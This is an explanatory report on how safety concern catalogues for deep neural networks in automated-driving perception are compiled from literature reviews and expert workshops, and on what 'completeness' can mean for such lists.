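# How machine-learning safety concern catalogues are derived, and whether they can be complete

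## What a safety concern catalogue is and what completeness means

A safety concern catalogue is a published list of the underlying reasons why a machine-learning component may fail dangerously, meant for reuse across projects. The best-developed catalogues cover deep neural networks, the layered statistical models that turn an automated vehicle's camera images into a list of the cars, pedestrians and signs around it. Developers train such a network on labelled examples instead of programming it rule by rule, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit the labels well enough. The trained network often works well, but engineers cannot tell from its parameters where it will fail, and they cannot test every situation that might occur on an open road. A catalogue gives them an initial list of known problems to look for and address one at a time.

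The idea goes back to four engineers at the German car-parts supplier Bosch. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) defined safety concerns as "underlying issues which may negatively affect the safety of a system". Under this definition, a concern either leads directly to a weakness in the component or makes the component's safety hard to assess. Test images that closely resemble training images are an example of the second kind. They don't make the network itself worse, but they inflate its test score, so the engineers no longer know how safe it is. Other papers use terms such as "AI hazard" and "AI safety concern" for much the same thing.

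### The causal chain

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. But a network can overlook a pedestrian without any such fault, while running exactly as its developers trained it. That kind of risk falls under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficiencies rather than faults.

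What counts as an insufficiency depends on the conditions in which the driving system is designed to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). These can include geography, weather, time of day, traffic and type of road. If someone takes a system developed for highways onto a mountain road, the resulting problems lie outside the ODD, and a catalogue need not account for them. An ODD is also a coarse description. It can list "intersection, rain, dusk" but not every pattern of pixels that such a scene might produce, and those pixels are the network's input.

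ISO 21448 models how an insufficiency leads to danger. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) adds safety concerns to the start of that model and illustrates the resulting chain with a stop sign. Suppose a network has to find traffic signs at an intersection where somebody has put up an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to confuse neural networks. The safety concern is brittleness, the tendency of networks to change their output sharply when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Because of brittleness, certain patterns make this network mispredict. This is a functional insufficiency, meaning a weakness in a component that is working as built. The patch is the triggering condition, the circumstance that activates the weakness. The network then fails to report the stop sign, which is the output insufficiency,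 and the car does not stop, which is the hazardous behaviour.

In their other example, the car meets a stop sign of a design that the network has never seen. The safety concern is that the developers did not train the network on similar signs, and the unfamiliar sign is the triggering condition. Again, the network does not recognise the sign correctly, and the car may drive on.

It may also stop if the network happens to mistake the new sign for another that orders a stop. An output can be wrong without being dangerous. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h whose network misses a pedestrian 500 metres away, which probably has no effect on safety. So a concern makes hazardous behaviour more likely but not certain, which is one reason it is hard to tell from accidents alone which concerns a list should contain.

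A list of wrong outputs would be short and probably much easier to finish than a catalogue of safety concerns, but it would be of little help to anyone trying to fix the network. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), a paper on neural networks for highly automated driving, gives five types of error as examples: reporting an object that is not there, missing one that is, getting its size or place wrong, giving an unreliable confidence value, and taking too long. It is hard to think of many more. Both stop-sign cases end in the same error, a missed sign. Engineers can counter the patch by training the network on adversarial examples or combining the camera with other sensors. For the unfamiliar sign, Abrecht and colleagues suggest monitoring for unseen data while the vehicle drives. An engineer who knows only that the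 network missed a sign has no basis for choosing between these remedies.

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with pedestrians. It cites evidence that standard object detectors find light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The bias may come from data collection, data preparation, the loss function (the formula that determines which errors training tries to reduce), or the measure developers used to evaluate the finished model. The source matters because more balanced data would not correct a badly chosen loss function.

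There is also a practical argument. Remedies usually have to fit a particular vehicle and its sensors, whereas concerns follow from the type of application and network. Abrecht and colleagues therefore expect that companies can reuse a list of concerns across projects but would have to adapt a list of remedies each time.

### The main catalogues and their sizes

Two of the most relevant lists remain. *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods* (Germi and Rahtu, 2022) covers deep learning for images in general. *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe and colleagues, 2020) names four insufficiencies on which to build a safety argument: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic, and instability.

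| Catalogue | Year | Scope | Entries | Stated way of derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willers and colleagues | 2020 | Neural networks for perception in driver assistance and automated driving | 9 | Technical discussion of how deep learning methods work |
| Sämann and colleagues | 2020 | Neural networks for perception in highly automated driving | 5 | Sorting weaknesses by input, inner workings, output and hardware demands |
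| Schwalbe and colleagues | 2020 | Neural networks for perception in vehicles | 4 | Insufficiencies set out as the starting point of a safety argument |
| Germi and Rahtu | 2022 | Deep learning for images | 9 | Study of the underlying causes of faults, stage by stage |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | 2023 | AI systems of all types, at first mainly neural networks | 24 | Literature review, consolidated on an industrial use case |
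| Abrecht and colleagues | 2024 | Neural networks for perception in automated driving, trained with supervision | 14 | Revision of the nine concerns of 2020 after discussion with experts |

The number of entries in a catalogue mostly reflects how finely it divides the concerns, so a catalogue with 24 entries is not necessarily better than one with 4. The clearest evidence comes from one author who divided the same material in two ways. In 2022, Germi and Rahtu listed unfitting metrics and incompatible benchmarks separately. *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications*, Germi's 2024 doctoral dissertation, combined them, reducing nine concerns to eight without dropping a topic. Conversely, a single entry in Willers and colleagues' catalogue, that the development data may be a poor approximation of the real world, corresponds to four of the fourteen entries in another 2024 catalogue.

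The number of entries in a catalogue also depends on its scope. The 24 hazards listed by Schnitzer and colleagues include harm to users' privacy and insufficient documentation. Both belong in a general process for managing AI risks, but harm to privacy would not explain why a car ran a stop sign. Germi and Rahtu list defective hardware, which Abrecht and colleagues exclude because they assume a system that is otherwise free of faults and leave faults to the other standard.

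A harder problem is that some entries are causes and others are effects. The five entries of Sämann and colleagues are missing properties: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. Abrecht and colleagues say that their fourteen entries are sources of insufficiencies, not the properties that a network lacks. Poor labels, for instance, are one cause of poor generalisation, so comparing the two lists largely means comparing causes with effects. Sämann and colleagues do discuss causes, such as the choice of data, network design and training, but they place them in another part of their framework, under "acquired reasons".

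Even this distinction holds only roughly. Two of the fourteen "sources" are brittleness and incomprehensibility, which are hard to tell apart from a lack of robustness and a lack of explainability. The list of 24 also mixes levels. It has separate entries for overfitting, where a network adapts too closely to its training data, and unreliability in corner cases, although overfitting is one reason networks become unreliable on unusual inputs. Abrecht and colleagues see no harm in overlapping entries, because a remedy that works on the overlap serves every concern involved. That seems right for engineering, but overlap is a problem for counting, because nobody can add two lists together or subtract one from the other without first deciding, entry by entry, which concerns are the same.

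Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, report that several taxonomies exist but none is generally accepted. They considered two documents from the international standards bodies. The first lists model properties such as robustness, predictability and fairness, which they found too broad for vehicle perception. The second names six properties, including domain shift and diversity, which they found too loosely tied to how networks behave technically. They used the five entries of Sämann and colleagues instead. The first document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the car industry's own specification for AI, but its stated scope does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO has had it marked for revision since February 2026.

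### Three senses of completeness

A catalogue is easy to make complete if its entries can be as broad as we like. The single entry "the network may be wrong" would cover every concern, but it would help nobody. Completeness is therefore only worth assessing when the entries are narrow enough to suggest a test or a remedy. It also has to be judged against a standard, and three are in use.

*Completeness relative to sources* means that the list includes every concern from a stated set of publications, experts or incidents. For example, a list based on forty papers is complete in this sense if it includes every concern named in them. Anyone can check this by reading the same papers. The list may still lack concerns that none of the forty papers mentions.

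*Completeness relative to a model* means that analysts have examined every deviation that a stated model of the system can express. For example, if a diagram shows three data flows and the analysts ask what happens when the data in each are missing, late or wrong, they have nine questions to answer. A reviewer can check completeness by counting the answers. But if the diagram begins at the camera, none of the nine questions will concern the people who labelled the training images.

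*Completeness relative to the world* means that the list includes every cause of dangerous failure. However far the vehicles drive, no accident investigation will find a cause that isn't on the list. This is the sense that matters to a passenger. Nobody can confirm it by inspecting the list, though a single accident with an unlisted cause would disprove it.

On an open road, where new things keep appearing, world-completeness seems somewhat less hopeless for concerns than for triggering conditions. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which the makers of many datasets did not foresee, so a network would generally mistake the rider for a pedestrian. The scooter was a new triggering condition, but it fell under an existing concern, "distributional shift over time" (the world drifting away from the training data), which had been on the list since 2020. A finite list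 of concerns could conceivably stay adequate while triggering conditions multiply without end. How reassuring this is depends on how broad the entries are, because an entry as broad as "the world changes" would cover nearly any surprise but give little warning of a particular one.

Authors readily concede that it is hard to show that a list of triggering conditions is complete. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) examined a network that finds the track ahead of a driverless regional train. From the ODD they derived the disturbances the network must withstand: sensor noise, difficult light, dust or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometrical distortions. They acknowledged that it is difficult to claim such a list is complete, and added a separate search for unknown conditions that might degrade performance.

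Authors write more confidently about the concerns themselves, and they seldom say what standard of completeness they mean. Germi and Rahtu make the boldest claim, criticising earlier lists as too vague or too shallow to address all potential concerns and calling their own "practical and complete". They went through the stages of training, evaluation and use, so the claim makes most sense as completeness relative to a model made up of those stages. They would still need to argue that nothing is missing within each stage. In the 2024 dissertation, Germi more modestly recommends using the list alongside other resources when building a safety case.

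Sämann and colleagues claim "comprehensive coverage" for their five categories. They partly justify this by saying that weaknesses appear when the input changes, when someone questions the inner workings, in the prediction, or in the demand for hardware. That too is a small model, and the claim is believable largely because the categories are so broad. In the same paper, they warn readers not to take their strategy as a comprehensive one for industry use. Abrecht and colleagues also use the word "comprehensive" for a list that grew out of expert discussions. Such discussions can directly support, at most, completeness relative to the experts who took part.

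Schnitzer and colleagues (2023) vary the most in how they describe their list. They hold that risk management has to ensure completeness in the risk sources it addresses. They call their list of 24 "comprehensive", then "initial" and "preliminary", and say they will extend it. In 2024, Schnitzer and colleagues based their method on a comprehensive list, which they described as "extensible" a few pages later. These statements are compatible if "comprehensive" means that the list covers the literature at the time of writing, but not if it means that the list covers every concern that exists.

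Other catalogues make weaker claims of completeness. Willers and colleagues called their list of nine concerns "concise" and did not say it was complete, though they wrote that releasing a vehicle requires showing that all concerns "are identified, understood and mitigated". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which surveys concerns about modern AI systems well beyond driving, has the plainest disclaimer. It sorts concerns into five layers, states that the layers may not cover the whole field, and offers them as a structured prompt for reviewers.

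### What a missing entry costs

Completeness matters because the lists are meant for use in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a manufacturer makes to show that a system is acceptably safe. In the method that Schnitzer and colleagues proposed in 2024, engineers break each concern on the list into goals and collect evidence that the system meets them. For the train, the entry "inaccurate data labels" led to a test of whether the labelling staff knew the guidelines, a manual check of a share of the labels, and an automatic search for suspicious ones. If the entry had been missing, the method would not have required any of these checks, and the finished safety case would have looked just as orderly.

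The method's recommended table has a row for each concern and the measures against it. The table shows which listed concerns have no measures, but not whether any concerns are missing from the list.

A deliberate exclusion, unlike an omission, leaves a record that others can dispute. In the train study, the team excluded adversarial attacks because the project's risk analysis rated their likelihood as negligible. The method requires the team to write that reasoning down and have specialists in safety, AI and railways approve it, so a reader who thinks an attack is more likely than the team assumed can challenge it.

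The damage may be smaller than this suggests, because a remedy for one concern can also help with another. For example, engineers might combine several sensors to defend against adversarial patches, which also helps with predictions that flicker from one video frame to the next. If flickering were missing from the list, the vehicle would be safer than the engineers could show in its safety case. But this extra protection would be accidental, and the engineers couldn't know how much of it they had.

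ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to do more than work through the list. They must validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios, which is what remains after they have treated what they know, is acceptable, and they must monitor vehicles in the field for new risks. These duties address unknown scenarios rather than unknown concerns as such, but a failure with an unlisted cause could still show up in the field data if it happens often enough to be noticed and somebody traces the wrong output back to its cause.

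Reusing a catalogue carries its omissions into the next analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues assessed the risks of neural networks in vehicle perception by taking the five entries from 2020 and working out hazards, attack scenarios and risk ratings for each. Poor labelling is not among the five, so it has no rating of its own in their assessment.

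## Building a list from published literature

The easiest way to start a catalogue is to collect concerns that others have already published. A systematic review does this formally. Reviewers set their rules for searching and selecting papers in advance, then report those rules and how many papers they found and kept. The resulting list can be complete relative to its sources, but reviewers can lose concerns at every step between the database and the finished list. A well-documented review lets readers see where this happened.

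### From search terms to a finished list

Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) recorded their literature search in detail in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*. They wanted to collect the challenges of using neural networks where errors can injure people, and the engineering methods that address them. They took keywords from papers that senior experts had suggested, and tested and reworded their search string over 13 rounds. The final string matched papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords included a term for neural networks, a term such as "safety" or "mission critical", and one of the words "challenge", "problem" or "risk". In September 2018 they ran it on Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and got 885 papers.

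The search would have missed a paper about labelling errors in pedestrian images unless its abstract mentioned safety. The team also skipped three other databases because earlier studies had found a large overlap with Scopus.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks of all kinds, gives some idea of how much a search string can miss. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI risk repository* that they searched Scopus and seven preprint servers in April 2024 for published classifications of AI risks. The search found only 21 of the 43 documents they accepted in that first round. They found another 13 by following citations to and from accepted documents, and experts suggested the remaining nine.

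The next step is screening. Adler and colleagues had two people judge each paper, mostly from its title, which left 185. They could not obtain the full texts of 28 of these, and they kept 43 of the 157 they could read. At the same rate, the missing papers would have added about eight more.

When a paper merely used a network in a safety-critical system, they kept it only if it reported at least one problem with the network, because they did not expect to learn much from authors who were unaware of any. This rule is sensible when time is short, but it meant that nobody checked the excluded papers for unreported problems, which a reviewer might have spotted.

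A team can look at all of 885 titles, but Slattery and colleagues had 17,288 records and needed a stopping rule. They used a program that learns from the reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front. They planned to stop once they had screened more than a tenth of the records and at least twice the number they expected to be relevant, had seen 50 in a row with nothing relevant, and had found four key papers they already knew. They met every condition except the last. One key paper was still several thousand places down the queue, which they attributed to a bug. When they switched to a different learning model, the paper appeared within the first two records. They stopped with 9,343 records unscreened. They could detect the fault because they already knew about the missing paper, but they had no such check for relevant papers that nobody on the team had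 heard of.

Reviewers then extract the candidate concerns. In Adler and colleagues' study, four people divided up the 43 papers, and only one person marked the relevant passages in each. The team also planned to record the characteristics of neural networks that give rise to each challenge, such as non-linearity, but dropped this because the papers rarely mentioned such characteristics and even more rarely linked them to a particular challenge. For someone compiling a catalogue of safety concerns, which was not the team's aim, this may be the study's most serious omission, because those characteristics are the closest thing to underlying causes.

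Merging synonyms is difficult because the same term can name different concerns. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A reviewer who merges items by name would lose one of these concerns. Reviewers also sometimes drop an item because they regard it as an effect of other items. Other works list "safety" as a separate item, but Steimers and Schneider (2022) left it out of *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, a list written for occupational safety, because they see it as the result of a reliable and robust system. Adler and colleagues grouped their passages into ten challenges, and say that others could group the literature differently. One of the ten, "verification and validation", is broad enough to cover almost any difficulty with testing.

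Finally, reviewers classify the risks they have collected, and the scheme they start from affects which risks they notice. Slattery and colleagues began with an existing taxonomy of language-model risks, which had six areas, and revised it whenever risks did not fit. Many of the risks that did not fit concerned failures and limitations of the AI system itself, so they added a seventh area. Most of the entries in a driving catalogue would not have fit the original six. Even the final scheme covers only 1,506 of the 1,725 risks they extracted, because the others lacked detail or did not meet their definition of a risk.

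Adler and colleagues say their systematic approach makes them confident that their ten challenges are a complete list of what researchers in the field are currently working on. This claim of completeness is relative to their sources, and it is reasonable apart from the losses described above.

### The derivation of the 24 hazards

Schnitzer and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, also derived their 24 hazards from the literature, but they describe their method in much less detail. They name no databases or search terms and don't report how many papers they read or rejected. They say they wanted to cover AI developers and users, industrial associations, standards bodies and civil society, across several sectors and technical tasks.

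The catalogue lists the works behind each hazard and classifies the hazard by life-cycle stage, mode and level. A team can use the life-cycle stage to decide when to look for a hazard. The mode determines how to treat it. Technical hazards have metrics and known remedies. Procedural hazards come from people's decisions and have no metric, so a developer might have to justify a choice in writing for a second person to review. Socio-technical hazards, such as discriminatory data, need both measurement and a judgement about values. The level determines who should act. Mainly the developers deal with hazards in the AI system itself, while a wider group that includes domain experts deals with those in the application around it.

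In the table, stage 1 is scoping, 2 is data collection and preparation, 3 is modelling, 4 is evaluation and deployment, and 5 is monitoring and maintenance.

| Hazard | Stages | Mode | Level | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
| Inappropriate degree of automation | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
| Inadequate performance requirements | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Procedural | System | 2 |
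| Insufficient development documentation | 1, 2, 3 | Procedural | System | 3 |
| Inappropriate transparency to end users | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
| Missing hardware requirements | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
| Untrustworthy data source | 2 | Procedural | System | 1 |
| Lack of data understanding | 2, 3 | Procedural | System | 2 |
| Discriminative data bias | 2 | Socio-technical | System | 2 |
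| Harm to data privacy | 2 | Socio-technical | System | 2 |
| Incorrect data labels | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
| Data poisoning | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
| Insufficient data representation | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
| Problems of synthetic data | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
| Inappropriate data splitting | 2 | Procedural | System | 2 |
| Poor model design choices | 1, 3 | Procedural | System | 2 |
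| Over- and underfitting | 3 | Technical | System | 2 |
| Lack of explainability | 3 | Socio-technical | System | 4 |
| Unreliability in corner cases | 3 | Technical | System | 3 |
| Lack of robustness | 3 | Technical | System | 4 |
| Uncertainty concerns | 3 | Technical | System | 2 |
| Operational data issues | 4 | Technical | Application | 1 |
| Data drift | 5 | Technical | System | 4 |
| Concept drift | 5 | Technical | System | 3 |

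Three quarters of the listed hazards are supported by at most two works (16 by two and two by only one). This does not make the hazards doubtful, since even overfitting, one of the best-known problems in machine learning, has only two citations. The authors presumably stopped citing once they had enough to support each entry. Of the two hazards with one citation, "untrustworthy data source" is supported by an international standards document about testing AI, and "operational data issues" by a process model for machine-learning projects. If the team had not read those two documents, the list might have had 22 entries and looked just as complete.

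The works also depend on one another. The 24 hazards draw on 21 works, and five of these account for 36 of the 55 citations. Two of the five are earlier lists of the same kind. The authors cite Steimers and Schneider for nine hazards, Willers and colleagues for eight, and at least one of the two for 15 of the 24.

Data drift, where the inputs gradually move away from the training data, is one of the most cited entries, but its four citations probably represent fewer than four independent observations. The cited works are the two earlier lists, a standards document on functional safety and AI, and a survey of methods for AI safety. The survey shares an author with Willers and colleagues' paper, and Steimers and Schneider had compared their own list with what appears to be the same survey. Such dependence also matters for any statistical estimate based on how often lists agree.

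When a team takes an entry from an earlier list, the agreement between the two lists is no extra evidence for that entry. Citations also don't show which of the earlier list's omissions the team took over. However, a team can cite a list without copying from it, and engineers at different companies could easily run into data drift independently.

The authors consolidated their list on one industrial project, a neural network for detecting dangerous ground faults in a power grid from voltage and current measurements. They say this focus is why the list mainly covers hazards of deep neural networks. This helps explain why they call it both comprehensive and preliminary. They interviewed the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours over three sessions, and they report on four of the hazards. They set discriminative bias aside, for instance, because the only data were electrical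 measurements. The interviews tested whether a team could work with the list, and were not designed to find hazards beyond the 24 already on it.

### How much one framework covers

When reviewers pool many lists, they can measure how much of the pool each list contains. The AI Risk Repository now holds 1,725 risk categories from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues found that a framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains on average. Supplementary tables in the 2024 preprint, *The AI Risk Repository*, give a range from 1 to 20, so no framework covers them all. When the repository was new and smaller, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks.

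A low figure often reflects a deliberately narrow scope. One of the documents deals only with risks from interactions among several AI systems, and it covers one subdomain. The figures can also overstate coverage, because a framework gets credit for a whole subdomain if it names a single risk there. The subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" would include most of a driving catalogue, so a list could omit half the known perception concerns without lowering its figure.

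The figures also depend on how people sorted the risks, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a single reviewer coded each one. They credit Steimers and Schneider with covering six subdomains, but not the compromise of privacy, although privacy is one of the eight headings Steimers and Schneider use. They count Schnitzer and colleagues' list, dated 2024 in the tables, as a separate framework that also covers six subdomains, although it draws on Steimers and Schneider.

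The average of one third does not apply directly to the driving catalogues, because none of them is in the pool. The reviewers excluded documents about a single sector. Their search string included "artificial intelligence" and "AI" but not "machine learning" or "neural network", so it could have missed some of the catalogues even without this exclusion.

The repository's first version had about 770 categories from 43 documents. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the team added nine frameworks and about 600 categories in April 2025, and another nine frameworks and about 200 categories that December. (These figures are rounded and don't add up to exactly 1,725.) The December additions include a taxonomy based on 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, another based on 135 incidents with chatbots, and a paper on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. In 2026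 the team published its journal article and a tool for browsing risks alongside incidents and governance documents, described in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, but neither added frameworks.

It is hard to tell how much of this growth comes from new risks. The team records each risk in its original wording, so the total must include many restatements. The team accepted 22 of 44 recommended documents up to March 2025, but only 9 of 78 from then until December. New frameworks may be running out, or people may just have recommended less suitable documents.

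### What the literature leaves out

Unlike most reviewers, Steimers and Schneider checked their list against real accidents. They give no search terms or counts, but they describe the order of their work. They first derived sources of risk from the research literature. Then they compared the result with a survey of quality-assurance measures, the draft EU regulation on AI and work by international standards bodies, and judged the technical part of their list complete by that measure. Finally, they looked at recent fatal accidents and asked whether a risk assessment based on the list would have had to address the deficiencies that investigators found. Some of the accidents involved weaknesses in the system hardware, the one source of risk missing from the list, so they added it.

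A driving catalogue might have left out hardware faults anyway, because ISO 26262 covers them. Engineers have also written a great deal about hardware faults, so the gap probably came more from the list's focus on what is new about AI than from a lack of literature. Even so, no comparison with published sources had shown the list to be incomplete, but the first comparison with accidents did.

A review confined to journals and conferences would probably also have gaps on process, because researchers can publish an improvement in robustness on a public set of images much more easily than an account of how a team chose its data supplier. The lists fit this pattern, though the evidence is thin and the two teams had different aims. Adler and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers, and their ten challenges include one broad entry for the development process and none for poor documentation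 or untrustworthy data. Schnitzer and colleagues also read standards documents, and ten of their 24 hazards are procedural. They cite standards documents under five of those ten hazards but only three of the 11 technical ones. Accepting only peer-reviewed papers would have removed the 41 preprints and reports among the repository's 74 documents.

Unpublished failures inside companies are a bigger problem. A manufacturer whose network fails an internal test has good reason to fix it but little reason to publish, and a literature search can't find an unpublished report. Nobody outside these companies can say how many such failures there are. Engineers at Bosch and Siemens wrote two of the catalogues, so some of this experience is published in a general form, but readers can't trace an entry back to the failures that may have prompted it.

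A review is also only as current as its last search. Adler and colleagues searched in 2018, before any of the catalogues compared in the previous section existed. The repository is much more current, but the team last reported a full database search in April 2024, and the 31 documents added since all came from recommendations. Keeping up takes a lot of work. The team published two updates in 2025, although it had said in *Repository Updates* (2024) that it intended to publish one every quarter.

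The best reply to these criticisms is that other people can repeat and extend a documented search. Adler and colleagues printed their search string in full, so anyone can run it for the years since 2018 or on the databases they skipped, or add words they left out. Slattery and colleagues registered their protocol in advance and published their data. A team updating the 24 hazards could read the 21 cited works but could not tell which others the authors had considered and rejected, so it would more or less have to start again.

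This advantage applies more to the searching than to the judgement that follows. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users would sort new risks in the same way. Anyone who repeats a search with the same terms will also miss the same papers. No search can find failures that nobody has written up, which is one reason some reviewers also hold workshops with practitioners.

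## Building a list from expert judgement

Engineers who have watched networks fail in test vehicles know about problems that nobody has published. Asking them can fill gaps in a literature review and make a list complete relative to the experts who took part. To check that completeness, a reader needs to know who the experts were, what they were asked and what happened when they disagreed. Published accounts often leave out at least one of these details.

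### Ways of asking experts

In the simplest method, the authors list the concerns they already know about, as Willers and colleagues appear to have done for the first Bosch list. Co-authors settle disagreements in private, so readers see only the version that everyone accepted.

In a workshop, invited engineers analyse a system together. Car companies routinely hold workshops for the hazard analysis that ISO 26262 requires, in which engineers list dangerous events and rate each one. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, compiling a sufficiently comprehensive set of events typically takes expert workshops and several rounds of review.

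*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers settled disagreements over 3,000 cases from such workshops, all concerning cars that accelerate or apply torque unintentionally. Two safety engineers, trained on the definitions and on borderline examples, reviewed each case independently. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer decided the rest. This rule suits ratings, because each case needs a single value, but it suits a list less well, because a list can keep a concern that only one expert believes in. A senior engineer who strikes out such a concern may be removing an entry that nobody else would have thought of.

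In interviews, experts answer separately or in small groups, and the researchers combine the answers under headings they choose. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which Knauss and colleagues asked 26 experts in five countries about the challenges of engineering autonomous cars. The answers included simulation, sensor models, the number of test cases and the hand-over between driver and vehicle. Interviewees don't have to agree, but a remark that fits none of the researchers' headings can easily be left out.

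### From nine concerns to fourteen

The Bosch list shows unusually clearly how a catalogue changes after experts comment on it, because Abrecht and colleagues published a mapping from the nine concerns of 2020 to the fourteen of 2024. They also sorted the new list into four categories so that a company can assign each concern to the right team.

| Concern in 2020 | Concern in 2024 | Category in 2024 | Change |
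|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Open-world context | Kept |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensibility | Network characteristics | Kept |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unknown predictions for rare cases | Analysis and evaluation | Kept |
| Brittleness | Brittleness | Network characteristics | Kept |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Leakage in the development cycle | Data preparation | Kept |
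| Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | Data preparation | Kept |
| Data a poor approximation of the real world | Limited specifiability of the ODD | Open-world context | Extended |
| (same) | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Open-world context | Extended |
| (same) | Susceptibility to data biases | Data preparation | Extended |
| (same) | Domain mismatch | Data preparation | Extended |
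| Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Network characteristics | Extended |
| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Analysis and evaluation | Extended |
| None | Idiosyncrasies of the model-building process | Network characteristics | New |
| None | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Analysis and evaluation | New |

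Six concerns stayed the same, three became six, and two are new. Three of the five additional entries come from splitting one old concern about data. Willers and colleagues had already mentioned biased data and varying camera positions under that concern, so the split mostly turned examples into entries. Abrecht and colleagues say they would rather add an entry than hide a difference that matters to engineers. For instance, a change of camera and a change in the world can both shift a network's input, and the same detector may pick up both, but developers cannot control how the world changes.

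The first new entry covers the choices developers make while building a model. The 2020 list left these out because its authors treated the training process as a black box. They now include training because its peculiarities may require extra analysis, such as checking whether the assumptions behind artificially altered training images are valid. A common loss function, for example, gives no extra weight to mistaking a person for road, which is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Remedies can also have side effects. Training a network to resist adversarial attacks, for instance, may make it worse on ordinary images.

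The second new entry concerns gaps between what people want from a network, what they specify and what they get. Abrecht and colleagues concede that intentions and requirements arguably belong to systems engineering, not to a list about networks. They added the entry anyway because a network's behaviour comes from its training, so two networks with the same test score can have entirely different weaknesses. They wanted the entry to get systems, safety and machine-learning engineers to talk to one another.

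Neither addition seems to depend on a kind of failure discovered after 2020. The authors describe general training problems, such as overfitting, as well documented. Instead, their view of what the list should cover changed. So a catalogue can omit a familiar problem for years because its authors misjudged what it should cover, and discussion with colleagues from other disciplines is a plausible way to notice the mistake.

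Abrecht and colleagues credit feedback from "various domain and safety experts" and from the engineers involved, but they describe no elicitation protocol. A reader can't tell how many people commented, what they were responding to, or whether they proposed concerns that the authors rejected. Two of the four authors had also written the 2020 list, and all four worked at Bosch. None of the original nine concerns was dropped. Perhaps all nine were sound, but commenters may also find it easier to refine the entries on an existing list than to question its structure.

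### The Swedish workshops

Borg and colleagues documented their method much more fully. Their project, SMILE, brought together the research institute RISE, the truck maker AB Volvo, Volvo Cars and two engineering companies, QRTech and Semcon. The partners held six monthly workshops on the difficulties of building safety-critical vehicle systems with deep neural networks. The paper does not give the number of participants. As a common example, the researchers used a camera system that detects animals on the road and can either miss an animal or report one that isn't there.

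The discussions fell into three areas: the robustness of the network, its combination with conventional components, and ways of verifying it. Participants talked about robustness constantly but used the word loosely, to mean roughly "trustworthiness". Some of their questions were much more specific. The group included both car and truck makers, and participants asked whether images recorded from a car's height were suitable for training a truck's network. They also asked what ISO 26262's requirement for complete test coverage could mean for a network, and whether they could treat a misclassification like a hardware failure. They favoured a "safety cage" as a remedy, meaning a monitor that switches control to conventional software when the input differs too much from the training data.

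Meanwhile, the researchers reviewed the literature, starting with 14 papers and following citations in both directions until they had 64. Two existing classification schemes did not fit the material, so the researchers made their own, with seven categories of challenge: state-space explosion (too many possible inputs to test), robustness, systems engineering, transparency, requirements specification, test specification and adversarial attacks.

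In the summer of 2017, they asked practitioners beyond the workshops to rate these categories. They recruited through the project's network and LinkedIn groups and received 49 responses, 20 from people in the car industry and 14 from aerospace. The respondents considered all seven categories important, and 29 rated robustness "extremely important". An advantage of a survey is that the spread of ratings shows disagreement without anyone having to settle it.

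Ratings can show that the entries on a list are relevant, but not whether any are missing. The survey's open question was more useful for finding missing entries. Sixteen people answered it, and eight of them said the findings did not match their expectations. The challenges these eight considered more important included two from outside the seven categories, uncertain sensor data and the gap in knowledge between industry and regulators. No respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the survey was better suited to finding gaps in the list's coverage of engineering practice than in its coverage of the networks themselves.

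The authors acknowledge that the workshops favoured industrial relevance over rigour and would be hard to replicate. They describe their two tracks of evidence as independent, but early project discussions helped start the literature review, and participants saw its interim results at the fourth workshop. Agreement between the tracks is therefore weaker evidence than if participants had written down their concerns first.

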